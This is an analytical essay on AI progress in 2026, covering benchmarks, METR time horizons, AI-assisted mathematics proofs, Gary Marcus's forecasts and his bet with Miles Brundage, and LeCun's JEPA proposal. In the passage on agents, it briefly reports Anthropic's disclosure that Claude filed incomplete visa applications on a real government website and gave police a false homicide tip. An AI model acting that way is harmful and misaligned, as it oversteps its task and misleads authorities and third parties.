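The 2026 models did very well on the measures that forecasters use most. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models reached 94 percent by September on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems. That is about three times the score that Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted for the end of the year.

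Epoch AI's audit for the second version of the benchmark corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to Backlist. Where an error affects the official answer, a grader marks a correct solution wrong, so scores from before and after the audit are not directly comparable. Models already score 94 percent, so the benchmark also has almost no room left to show whether the 2027 models are better.

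METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a set success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time people took to do the same task. In November 2026 METR updated its results with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That rate, a tenfold increase in a year, is slightly faster than METR's earlier estimate of one doubling every four months.

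Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in earlier years came from crossing that easy stretch. The frontier is now well past it, so recent doublings probably represent more progress than some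 of the early ones.

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score, which makes it less likely to saturate than any single test. The top score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that the speedup began in April 2024 and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up in October. April is five months before OpenAI released a reasoning model, so either the estimate is imprecise or something else also contributed. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index as of November 2026.

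### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems have an advantage over benchmarks because a model cannot have seen their solutions in training. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error.

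The model did this work largely without an expert steering it. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. It made progress on 372 of them, or about 9 percent, but that count includes partial progress, so the number solved is lower. People chose the problems and still have much of the checking to do, since only about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can verify, by the count of the Xena Project (2026).

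The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on November 20, involved more human guidance. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

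The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the original result and its extension to a wider family of functions. He also confirmed a version of the proof that had shrunk to 76,000 lines by November 25.

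Lean can verify that a proof is correct but not who supplied the ideas. A skeptic can reasonably ask how far the model would have gotten without a mathematician choosing the direction, and we can't tell from Alpöge's account. OpenAI's manuscripts help answer that question because the model produced them with so little guidance, though the problems were less famous. Together, these results make it hard to argue that the models only recombine known solutions. They also came from what Marcus calls a hybrid, since a symbolic program checked the work.

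Both results are strong evidence for claim C (the whole package keeps improving models quickly). They are only weak evidence about what scale or pretraining contributed, because OpenAI hasn't released the model behind its manuscripts and mathematics suits RL unusually well.

### Reliability and work that is hard to check

A model can prove a famous theorem and still make mistakes on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had answered incorrectly. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

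The drop from about 97 to 86 percent is partly arithmetic. A model that is right 97 percent of the time on each independent try would get a question right five times in a row about 86 percent of the time. Requiring more repetitions would lower the same model's score. So the 86 percent figure is useful for comparing models on this test, but it isn't a general measure of how often they fail. The questions also came from known failures, so the test is harder than everyday use. Even so, someone who relies on a model to do the same simple task many times will notice the errors.

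Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text, because more reasoning can't do much for a model that has misread the picture.

Models also do worse on work without a clear right answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of its index, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

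OpenAI's figures also support this. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. The overall rate is much lower than might be expected of a model with a time horizon of a work week, perhaps because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, while real research tasks depend on context that nobody has written down. OpenAI's staff may also hand over tasks that they suspect are hard. The success rate was 23 percent in March, so the gap is closing quickly.

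### What caused the gains

A new model may be better because of pretraining, RL, test-time compute or scaffolding, and a release usually changes all four. Researchers inside a lab could isolate the effect of pretraining.

One way to measure the effect of size is to compare base models, which have finished pretraining but have had no RL. Researchers would train a small one and a large one with the same design on the same kind of data, then measure their loss on text neither has seen and their scores on a fixed set of tests. The design has to be the same because developers also find ways to get more out of the same compute, and comparing models from different years would mix those improvements with the effect of size.

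The other way is to give both sizes the same later training, then test them with the same software and the same limit on reasoning. This is closer to what users get, but "the same later training" could mean equal numbers of attempts at tasks or equal compute. Each attempt takes more compute on the larger model, so with equal compute it gets less practice.

The contributions of pretraining and RL may also depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model scores 40 on some test after a little RL and 60 after a lot, while a large one scores 50 and 85. The larger size then adds 10 points with a little RL and 25 with a lot. If a company moves from the small model with a little RL to the large one with a lot, the score rises by 45 points. There is no single correct way to divide that gain between pretraining and RL, so a skeptic could correctly credit the larger size with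 10 points and a proponent could correctly credit it with 25.

Laboratories have disclosed very little about model scale and its effects since 2025, and most of the public evidence comes from comparing models that differ in several ways at once. The best-known comparison is between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 outperformed the larger GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, which shows that RL was the better investment at the time. It doesn't show that pretraining had stopped helping, because OpenAI never released a GPT-4.5 with GPT-5's later training. Epoch AI thinks adding that training would have taken too much time and experimental compute while competitors were catching up.

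Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked the algorithmic improvements of its rivals. If so, Grok 4 is a poor test of size, but proponents of pretraining could offer the same explanation for almost any disappointing large model.

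Claude Mythos Preview is the most interesting case from 2026. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of Epoch AI's index. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, it estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.28, depending on which earlier model it took as the turning point. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI, and withheld the details as too sensitive. This doesn't show whether the advance came in pretraining or in RL.

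Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the earlier trend according to its system card. A leak had described Mythos as part of a new tier of models larger than Opus. If the leak was accurate, Anthropic announced models of two sizes in the same month, and the larger one was far ahead. This is probably the best public hint that making models larger still improves them. But Anthropic hasn't said whether the two had the same later training, and it may have finished Mythos well before announcing it.

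By November METR had found that Anthropic's scores on the same index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. This complicates the four drivers, because AI that speeds up research improves all of them. A developer might get a better model from the same compute because its researchers tried more ideas.

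Outsiders can remove test-time compute from a comparison by making a model answer without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports such a test ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). Astra's 50 percent time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. The researchers who ran the test had earlier predicted that the horizon would be about 30 minutes at the end of the decade. The result is imprecise because Astra solved nearly all the tasks.

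The test is good evidence that Astra's gains come partly from improvements to the model itself, whether through pretraining or RL, and not only from thinking for longer. Dividing Astra's work-week horizon with reasoning by its half-hour horizon without it wouldn't measure the contribution of test-time compute, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

The 2026 models improved most on work that can be checked and remain weak at designing evaluations or judging arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary, RL has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Larger pretraining runs should help more evenly, since they expose a model to text on every subject, so the uneven gains are consistent with RL being the main driver. But judgment may be harder to learn by any method, in which case the same pattern would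 appear whatever the cause.

Test-time compute has also become more plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Companies can therefore let a model reason for longer, or run several copies on one problem, without training a bigger one. A fair comparison of two models should report how much computation each used per task, but headline scores are often published without that figure.

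The labs probably already have much of the missing evidence. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, said companies need to run experiments to find the right methods before committing to a long pretraining run. Such experiments would typically involve training models at several smaller sizes, which is the comparison claim B calls for. Until a developer publishes a comparison at 2026 scale, outsiders can say with confidence that the models improved and roughly how much more compute went into them, but they won't know how much the extra pretraining helped.

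## Gary Marcus's forecasts for 2025 to 2027

Marcus denies claim D, that scaling today's methods is enough for AGI or for reliable systems, and wants neurosymbolic AI and world models instead. He accepts that models improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* recounts his 2022 argument about this with the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander had predicted that the flaws of the image generator DALL-E would be fixed quickly, because most of the flaws Marcus had listed in GPT models had disappeared in later versions. Marcus granted that the models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away.

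He therefore expects errors to persist however high benchmark scores get, so benchmarks can't easily refute his forecast. Marcus also made a forecast that is easier to refute, a list of tasks that machines will still fail at by the end of 2027. He wrote it for a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI.

### The 25 predictions for 2025

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, 17 with high confidence, six with medium confidence and two with low. At the end of the year he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. He had given no probabilities, but if "high confidence" meant about 90 percent, he should have expected 15 or 16 to be correct, so by his own count he was about as accurate as he had implied.

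Most of the 17 predictions have little to do with scaling. Marcus predicted, for example, that the United States would regulate AI lightly, that driverless cars would stay in a modest number of cities and that few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to AI. Six bear on what larger models can do. He forecast that AGI would not arrive and that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in the bet. He also predicted that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would each "continue to haunt" generative AI, and that AI agents would be endlessly hyped but remain "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases".

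The three forecasts about unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors are nearly the same forecast, because a model that invents facts and makes reasoning errors is unreliable. Counting them as three hits inflates the total. They also set no threshold, so errors in one of every ten thousand answers might still count as "haunting" users. Some people, such as Suleyman, did disagree with these forecasts, though his own threshold was just as loose.

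The forecast about agents is the best test on the list because prominent people had predicted the opposite. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known public predictions, lists Sam Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025 as missed. It also lists as missed Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's old prediction about radiologists, both of which Marcus had disputed. By September 2026 the site had settled five forecasts and graded only one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high school students. However, the site collects the loudest predictions, and it is fairly easy to do better than those.

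Marcus's forecast was weakest on coding. Todd, who later scored his own and other people's forecasts, had expected AI to reach 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 53 percent a year early. Programming is too large a profession to count as a very narrow use case, but a model that fails almost half the problems is not reliable, so the forecast still held for 2025.

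Marcus's forecast about agents has held up less clearly in 2026. Most forecasters on a panel that Todd joined expected METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. At that success rate, models still fail one in five tasks of that length, and people have to find the failures. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people couldn't review the extra code fast enough. It also relays Anthropic's disclosure that Claude, during evaluations and internal use, had filed incomplete visa applications on a real government website and given the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Agents now do much longer tasks than Marcus's forecast might have suggested, but people still have to supervise them.

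Marcus's most interesting forecast for 2025 was one of two he made with low confidence. He wrote that there might be no "GPT-5 level" model that year, meaning one that the community agreed was a huge leap in every area. Instead, models such as o1 might become very good at tasks for which companies can generate high-quality synthetic data, and only incrementally better than GPT-4 elsewhere. He was doubting claim B (the lower loss from pretraining brings abilities worth its cost) and predicting that claim C (the whole package keeps improving models quickly) would hold only in some areas. OpenAI did release a model named GPT-5 in August, which Marcus called underwhelming, and the strongest gains since then have come in mathematics and coding. Marcus deserves more credit for this forecast than for his safer ones because he named a mechanism and a pattern that could have failed to appear.

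The financial predictions did less well. Marcus wrote, with medium confidence, that the valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025. At the end of the year he was still waiting for the fall, and wrote that valuations might rise first. This fits davegoldblatt's audit of his newsletter, which found that his specific technical criticisms were his most accurate claims, though language models did the grading.

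### The predictions for 2026

Marcus published a shorter list for 2026. It has five forecasts and what he called a metaprediction, a prediction about his predictions.

| Forecast for 2026 | Kind | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Technical | Holding for 2026 on Marcus's standard; open for 2027 |
| Home robots such as Optimus and Figure will be "all demo and very little product" | Technical | Holding |
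| Work on world models, neurosymbolic AI and other new approaches will escalate | Technical | True, but without a threshold |
| 2025 will be known as the year of the peak bubble | Financial | Doubtful |
| The backlash against generative AI will grow, AI will become an issue in the midterm elections, and Trump may eventually distance himself from AI | Political | Backlash visible; no sign of Trump's distancing |
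| These predictions will be less accurate than those for 2025 | Metaprediction | Probably true |

Marcus forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he doubted that many people would still disagree in public. He noted that Sutskever and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had both voiced concerns. But in September, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. A few days earlier, Musk had predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The forecast therefore has more opponents than Marcus expected, so its outcome will be better evidence of who was right than if almost nobody had disputed it. Marcus and Brundage also agree that success on eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence of AGI.

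Marcus (2026) reports in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Rodney Brooks told him no deployed humanoid robot is "on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human". Brooks has been making the same prediction for years, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he has spent a career building robots. A home robot that can't load a dishwasher is weak evidence about language models, because the obstacles include hands, batteries and safety as well as intelligence.

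Marcus's forecast about new approaches came true if investment counts, since LeCun's and Sutskever's companies have together raised billions of dollars. But few proponents of scaling would have ruled this out, and investment in world models doesn't show that they work.

#### The bubble

Marcus's claim about the bubble is the boldest item on the list, but it had a reasonable basis in 2025. That August, Fortune (2025) listed the disappointing launch of GPT-5 and the enormous spending on data centers among the warning signs. It cited a calculation that data center investment had contributed as much to economic growth in the first half of the year as consumer spending, which makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Marcus called the excitement over the software company Oracle in September 2025 "the beginning of the end".

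The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in July 2026. The superforecasters Todd cites had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic went public on November 19, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Marcus's complaint, though, has always been that the profits, not the revenue, don't justify the investment. *AI Forecast Ledger* also relays a report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections in October. But a company doesn't usually manage a stock market debut of that size a year after Wall Street has lost confidence in its industry.

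The market then fell. On November 5, 2026, Marcus suggested in a headline that the bubble "may finally have popped", and the next day he put the loss at $2.5 trillion. If he was right, the bubble peaked in 2026, not 2025. The fall by itself is also a poor measure of confidence in AI, because Nvidia lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the same weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI #196* that the market dropped so far that Trump intervened to reinstate him.

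Marcus could still be right, because he forecast what 2025 "will be known as". If prices keep falling, historians may decide that the turn began with Oracle. But a forecast about how people will remember a year has no deadline, and a strict scorer would mark the date as wrong and the direction as undecided.

#### The backlash

A journalist interviewing Altman in September 2026 asked him about "the AI backlash" as an established fact, and some mathematicians joined that backlash. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics that condemned OpenAI for releasing its October manuscripts. He adds that the group doesn't speak for mathematicians as a whole. Marcus's forecast that AI would become an election issue could mean that candidates talked about it or that it changed votes.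 The first is easy to satisfy, and only surveys of voters could show the second. Trump rescued the head of the leading AI chipmaker, which is the opposite of keeping his distance, though Marcus did write "may eventually".

The metaprediction protects Marcus a little, because it comes true if his other predictions fail, but he gave a good reason for it. He thought the field had become more open to new ideas, which made genuine progress more likely and forecasting harder.

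Of the six forecasts, only the one about AGI concerns what the general models of 2026 would be able to do. None mentions mathematics, where the models surprised almost everyone.

### Mathematics and the exchange with Eric Schmidt

Marcus had been skeptical of AI in mathematics for some time. In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, Davis and Marcus (April 2025) warned about data leakage, which happens when a test problem is already in a model's training data. A high score then shows little about the model's mathematical ability. Ernest Davis also framed the mathematics task in the bet.

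In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast rapid progress by AI on open mathematical problems, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd, who recounts the exchange, names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw the progress of 2026. By October AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Schmidt was right about the main point, but Todd doesn't quote the forecast, so we can't tell from his account whether every detail came true on time.

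This is the clearest miss in Marcus's record. If "pure fantasy" meant a 5 percent chance and Schmidt meant 50 percent, the likelihood ratio is ten to one in Schmidt's favor. Many others were wrong too. Todd, an optimist, had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86, close to the worst possible. But Marcus had a specific reason for doubt, that neural networks extrapolate badly beyond their training data, so his miss is evidence against that reason, while a merely cautious forecaster's miss would not be.

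Marcus's comments on AI results in mathematics have become steadily more respectful, but his conclusion hasn't changed. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus found the results impressive but their importance hard to judge, since neither company had explained much about its system. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an old belief about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026). Around the same time, he objected on X that there was "not a shred of evidence" that success on such checkable problems carries over to everything else. He also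 complained that outsiders didn't know how many attempts had failed.

Marcus (2026) responded similarly the day after OpenAI released mathematical results in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, he pointed out that the company had not described its procedure or the model's design, training or failure rate. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the model had written each proof in one go and then checked it in Lean, or had revised it repeatedly with Lean until it worked. He wrote that the system could therefore be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality.

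That was a fair criticism of how OpenAI published, and it was soon partly answered. The model had made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems it was given. The question about Lean matters most, because a model that needed thousands of rounds of checking would be much less useful in fields that have nothing like Lean.

Marcus wrote about the Riemann proof on November 22, two days after its release. He called it "truly, genuinely amazing" in Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, and then gave his reasons for not changing his mind:

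- Alpöge guided the work for months, and current AI could not have done it alone.
- The proof ran to 250,000 pages and had so far taught mathematicians no general technique.
- It relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people spent years writing. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing like it.

Marcus compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, a wonderful use of brute force that didn't generalize to much else.

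The argument from human guidance is partly a dispute over credit. Singal (2026) notes in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that Alpöge credited Claude more than himself, and only a second attempt without him could show how far Claude would have gotten alone. The proof stayed at 250,000 pages for at most five days before Anthropic used Claude to shorten it by more than 99 percent.

The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers questions about tax law. Marcus's stronger argument is that mathematical work can be checked unusually well. He predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have.

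His opponents accept the point about checking but draw a different conclusion from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Marcus thinks checkable work is a small, isolated area, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it includes the one activity that would let AI improve at all the others. Progress in AI research at the laboratories in 2027 will bear on this central disagreement more than further theorems will.

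Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains instead about conduct. He describes a "neverending shell game" in which people deny that AI can do something, say after it succeeds that no one ever denied it, and then name the next thing it can't do. A commenter under *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a February 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, had made the same point about Marcus as a joke, imagining him announcing that AI had solved only five of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and needed a new approach for the last.

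The charge is partly right. Marcus predicted that mathematics would benefit most from checkable answers, but he also called Schmidt's forecast a fantasy, and he doesn't mention it in either of his replies to the autumn results. In his favor, he has put in writing a list of tasks that he can't change later.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus and Brundage announced their bet on December 30, 2024. Brundage had left OpenAI that October after six years there and was optimistic about the pace of AI progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. If AI systems can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the outcome decides only who picks the charities.

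A panel of judges, chosen by mutual agreement, will decide the bet. The judges may consult anyone and take months if they need to. They will assess whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, suggested as a million dollars of compute and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A task can therefore count even if no company has built a product for it. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but they may not use ten completely separate systems. The tasks come from proposals Marcus made in 2023 and 2024. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on robot hardware.

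#### What the odds mean

Brundage stands to lose ten times as much as he can win. If he thinks the probability of winning is p, his expected gain is

$$2{,}000 \times p - 20{,}000 \times (1 - p)$$

which is zero when p is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91 percent. The terms are favorable to him only if he is more confident than that. The promise to donate in any case leaves the arithmetic alone, provided that each man values a gift to his own favorite charity as much as the cash.

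The same calculation shows very little about Marcus's beliefs. The bet favors him if he thinks AI has less than a 91 percent chance of doing the eight tasks, so even someone who put the chance at 80 percent should accept it. Marcus and Brundage warned readers not to infer Marcus's views from the odds, which reflect Brundage's strong confidence.

In an early 2025 snapshot of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. If he wins, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.03, and a forecast of 91 percent for Brundage gets 0.83 (lower is better). If Brundage wins, the scores are 0.69 and 0.01. The same forecasters doubted that AI would do eight tasks in three years, but they weren't skeptical of AI in general. They gave a 99 percent chance that AI would read a novel and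 reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and a 90 percent chance that it would turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into checkable form by then.

#### The ten tasks

The bet describes the first four tasks as ones ordinary adults can do, the next two as requiring an expert, and the last four as hard for the most able people. For several tasks, success depends on how a single word is interpreted.

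1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters. Visual perception was the models' main weakness in Google's test of easy questions, so this task is less safe than it looks.
2. Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text. This is probably the easiest of the ten for a current model, and the only likely argument is over how many wrong answers "reliably" allows.
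3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*, without obvious hallucinations. A model writing alone might slip. But a million dollars pays for a great many checks of each sentence against its source, and the bet allows them.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it. Success in mathematics says little about this, because a game has to be seen and played in real time. It may be the hardest of the four tasks that ordinary adults can do.
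5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases. Software can look up every citation in a legal database and reject the ones that don't exist. A brief that misdescribes a real case would be a bad brief, but it wouldn't break the rule about inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking with a non-expert, without just gluing together existing libraries. Read literally, "bug-free" rules out nearly all human programmers. The 76,000 lines of the shortened Riemann proof come closest, since Lean has checked every step, but they are a proof and not a program that some customer asked for. If the judges accept the standard of a good professional, the task is within reach.
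7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human involvement. Marcus named this in September as something only the smartest people can do. No measurement can settle it, so the judges would have to rely on taste, perhaps by having readers compare books without knowing who wrote them.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human involvement. The same difficulty applies.
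9. Come up with paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement. The Riemann proof is grand enough but probably fails on involvement, because Alpöge steered it. OpenAI's manuscripts did much better on involvement, though people still chose the problems. One of the results is a method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, that needs slightly fewer steps than mathematicians had thought possible. Aaronson expects no direct practical use from it, though he has no doubt that the ideas in the manuscripts would lead to useful things once people understood them. The judges would also have to decide whether mathematics is science.
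10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into symbolic form that a computer can check. The original task covered arbitrary proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage restricted it to proofs that quote only theorems and definitions already in formal libraries, or a limited number of pages away from them. The test is 20 papers from different areas, and the AI must get all 20 right.

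The amended tenth task is strict because a system must succeed on all 20 papers. One that succeeds on 95 percent of papers would pass only about 36 percent of the time, and it needs nearly 97 percent for an even chance. But the task allows Lean and mathlib, so Marcus's main objection to the Riemann result, that it relied on them, doesn't apply. AI has already written Lean proofs of new results far harder than those in most published papers. Translating someone else's argument into Lean is a different skill, because mathematicians leave out steps they consider obvious, but it seems unlikely to be harder.

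On September 2, 2026, before the mathematical results of October and November, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Many people would already have disputed this for the novel and the legal brief. Today they would also dispute it for the proofs and, with somewhat less confidence, for the obituaries and the film. The disagreement comes mostly from the standard used. Marcus seems to judge whether any system does a task dependably now, while the bet depends on whether someone could build such a system for about a million dollars.

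Even on a generous reading, if AI does all seven tasks that don't involve prize-level work, Brundage still needs it to produce a Pulitzer-caliber pair of books, an Oscar-caliber screenplay or a Nobel-caliber discovery to win. A reader commented under the announcement that these three tasks go beyond what AGI should require and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

As an illustration with invented numbers, if AI had an 85 percent chance at each of the seven tasks and a 30 percent chance at each of the three prize tasks, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least eight successes would be about 30 percent. That is far below the 91 percent at which Brundage breaks even. The outcomes won't really be independent, because a panel that reads "reliably" strictly will probably read "Nobel-caliber" strictly too. Brundage's best hope is a lenient panel and a discovery that AI makes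 in 2027 without human direction.

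## Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever: forecasts that a new method is needed

Marcus bet that machines would fail at specific tasks, while Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever forecast that the current way of building models lacks something essential, which someone will have to find. Both men helped create that way of building models. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist. LeCun has publicly described the method he proposes as a replacement and has given many dates for it, while Sutskever keeps his ideas private and has given one wide range of years.

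### LeCun's argument

In July 2026, at the RAISE Summit, a technology conference in Paris, LeCun said that the public text on the internet totals about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the amount of data that reaches a child's visual cortex in the first four years of life. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes his conclusion: "A four-year-old has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs." For a child awake eleven hours a day, that is about 1.7 megabytes a second. LeCun thinks most of what there is to learn about the physical world comes through the senses and never gets into text.

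Counting bytes is a crude way to compare sight with text. Each moment of sight is nearly the same as the one before, so a byte of it carries much less new information than a byte of text. Sutskever makes the opposite comparison, telling Patel that a fifteen-year-old has had a tiny fraction of a model's pretraining data and knows much less than the model, but knows it more deeply. LeCun's argument can still hold, because it requires only that seeing and handling things teaches what text describes badly.

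LeCun explained the rest of his reasoning in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. A language model learns by predicting the next word. It can give every possible word a probability because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Some developers cut video into small squares and treat them like words, but LeCun thinks this works poorly because the earlier frames don't contain the information needed to predict every detail of the later ones. He had worked on video prediction for at least ten years and was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

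Scientists deal with unpredictable detail by ignoring it. LeCun's example is the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature without tracking any single molecule. He wants a neural network to learn for itself what to ignore. His design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns an observation into an abstract description. Another, the predictor, predicts the description of what comes next. With E for the encoder, P for the predictor, x for an observation and a for an action, training tries to reduce

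$$\text{error} = \lVert P(E(x_t), a_t) - E(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Because the error is measured between descriptions rather than pixels, the encoder can leave out details that the predictor cannot predict. A model shown a glass sliding off a table could learn that it will fall and break without predicting where each piece lands.

The error in the formula is also zero if the encoder gives every observation the same description, even though the system has then learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA consists of preventing it. On a May 2026 podcast, summarized in Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, LeCun discussed a recent remedy that pushes the encoder's descriptions to spread out in a bell curve, so that they can't all be the same.

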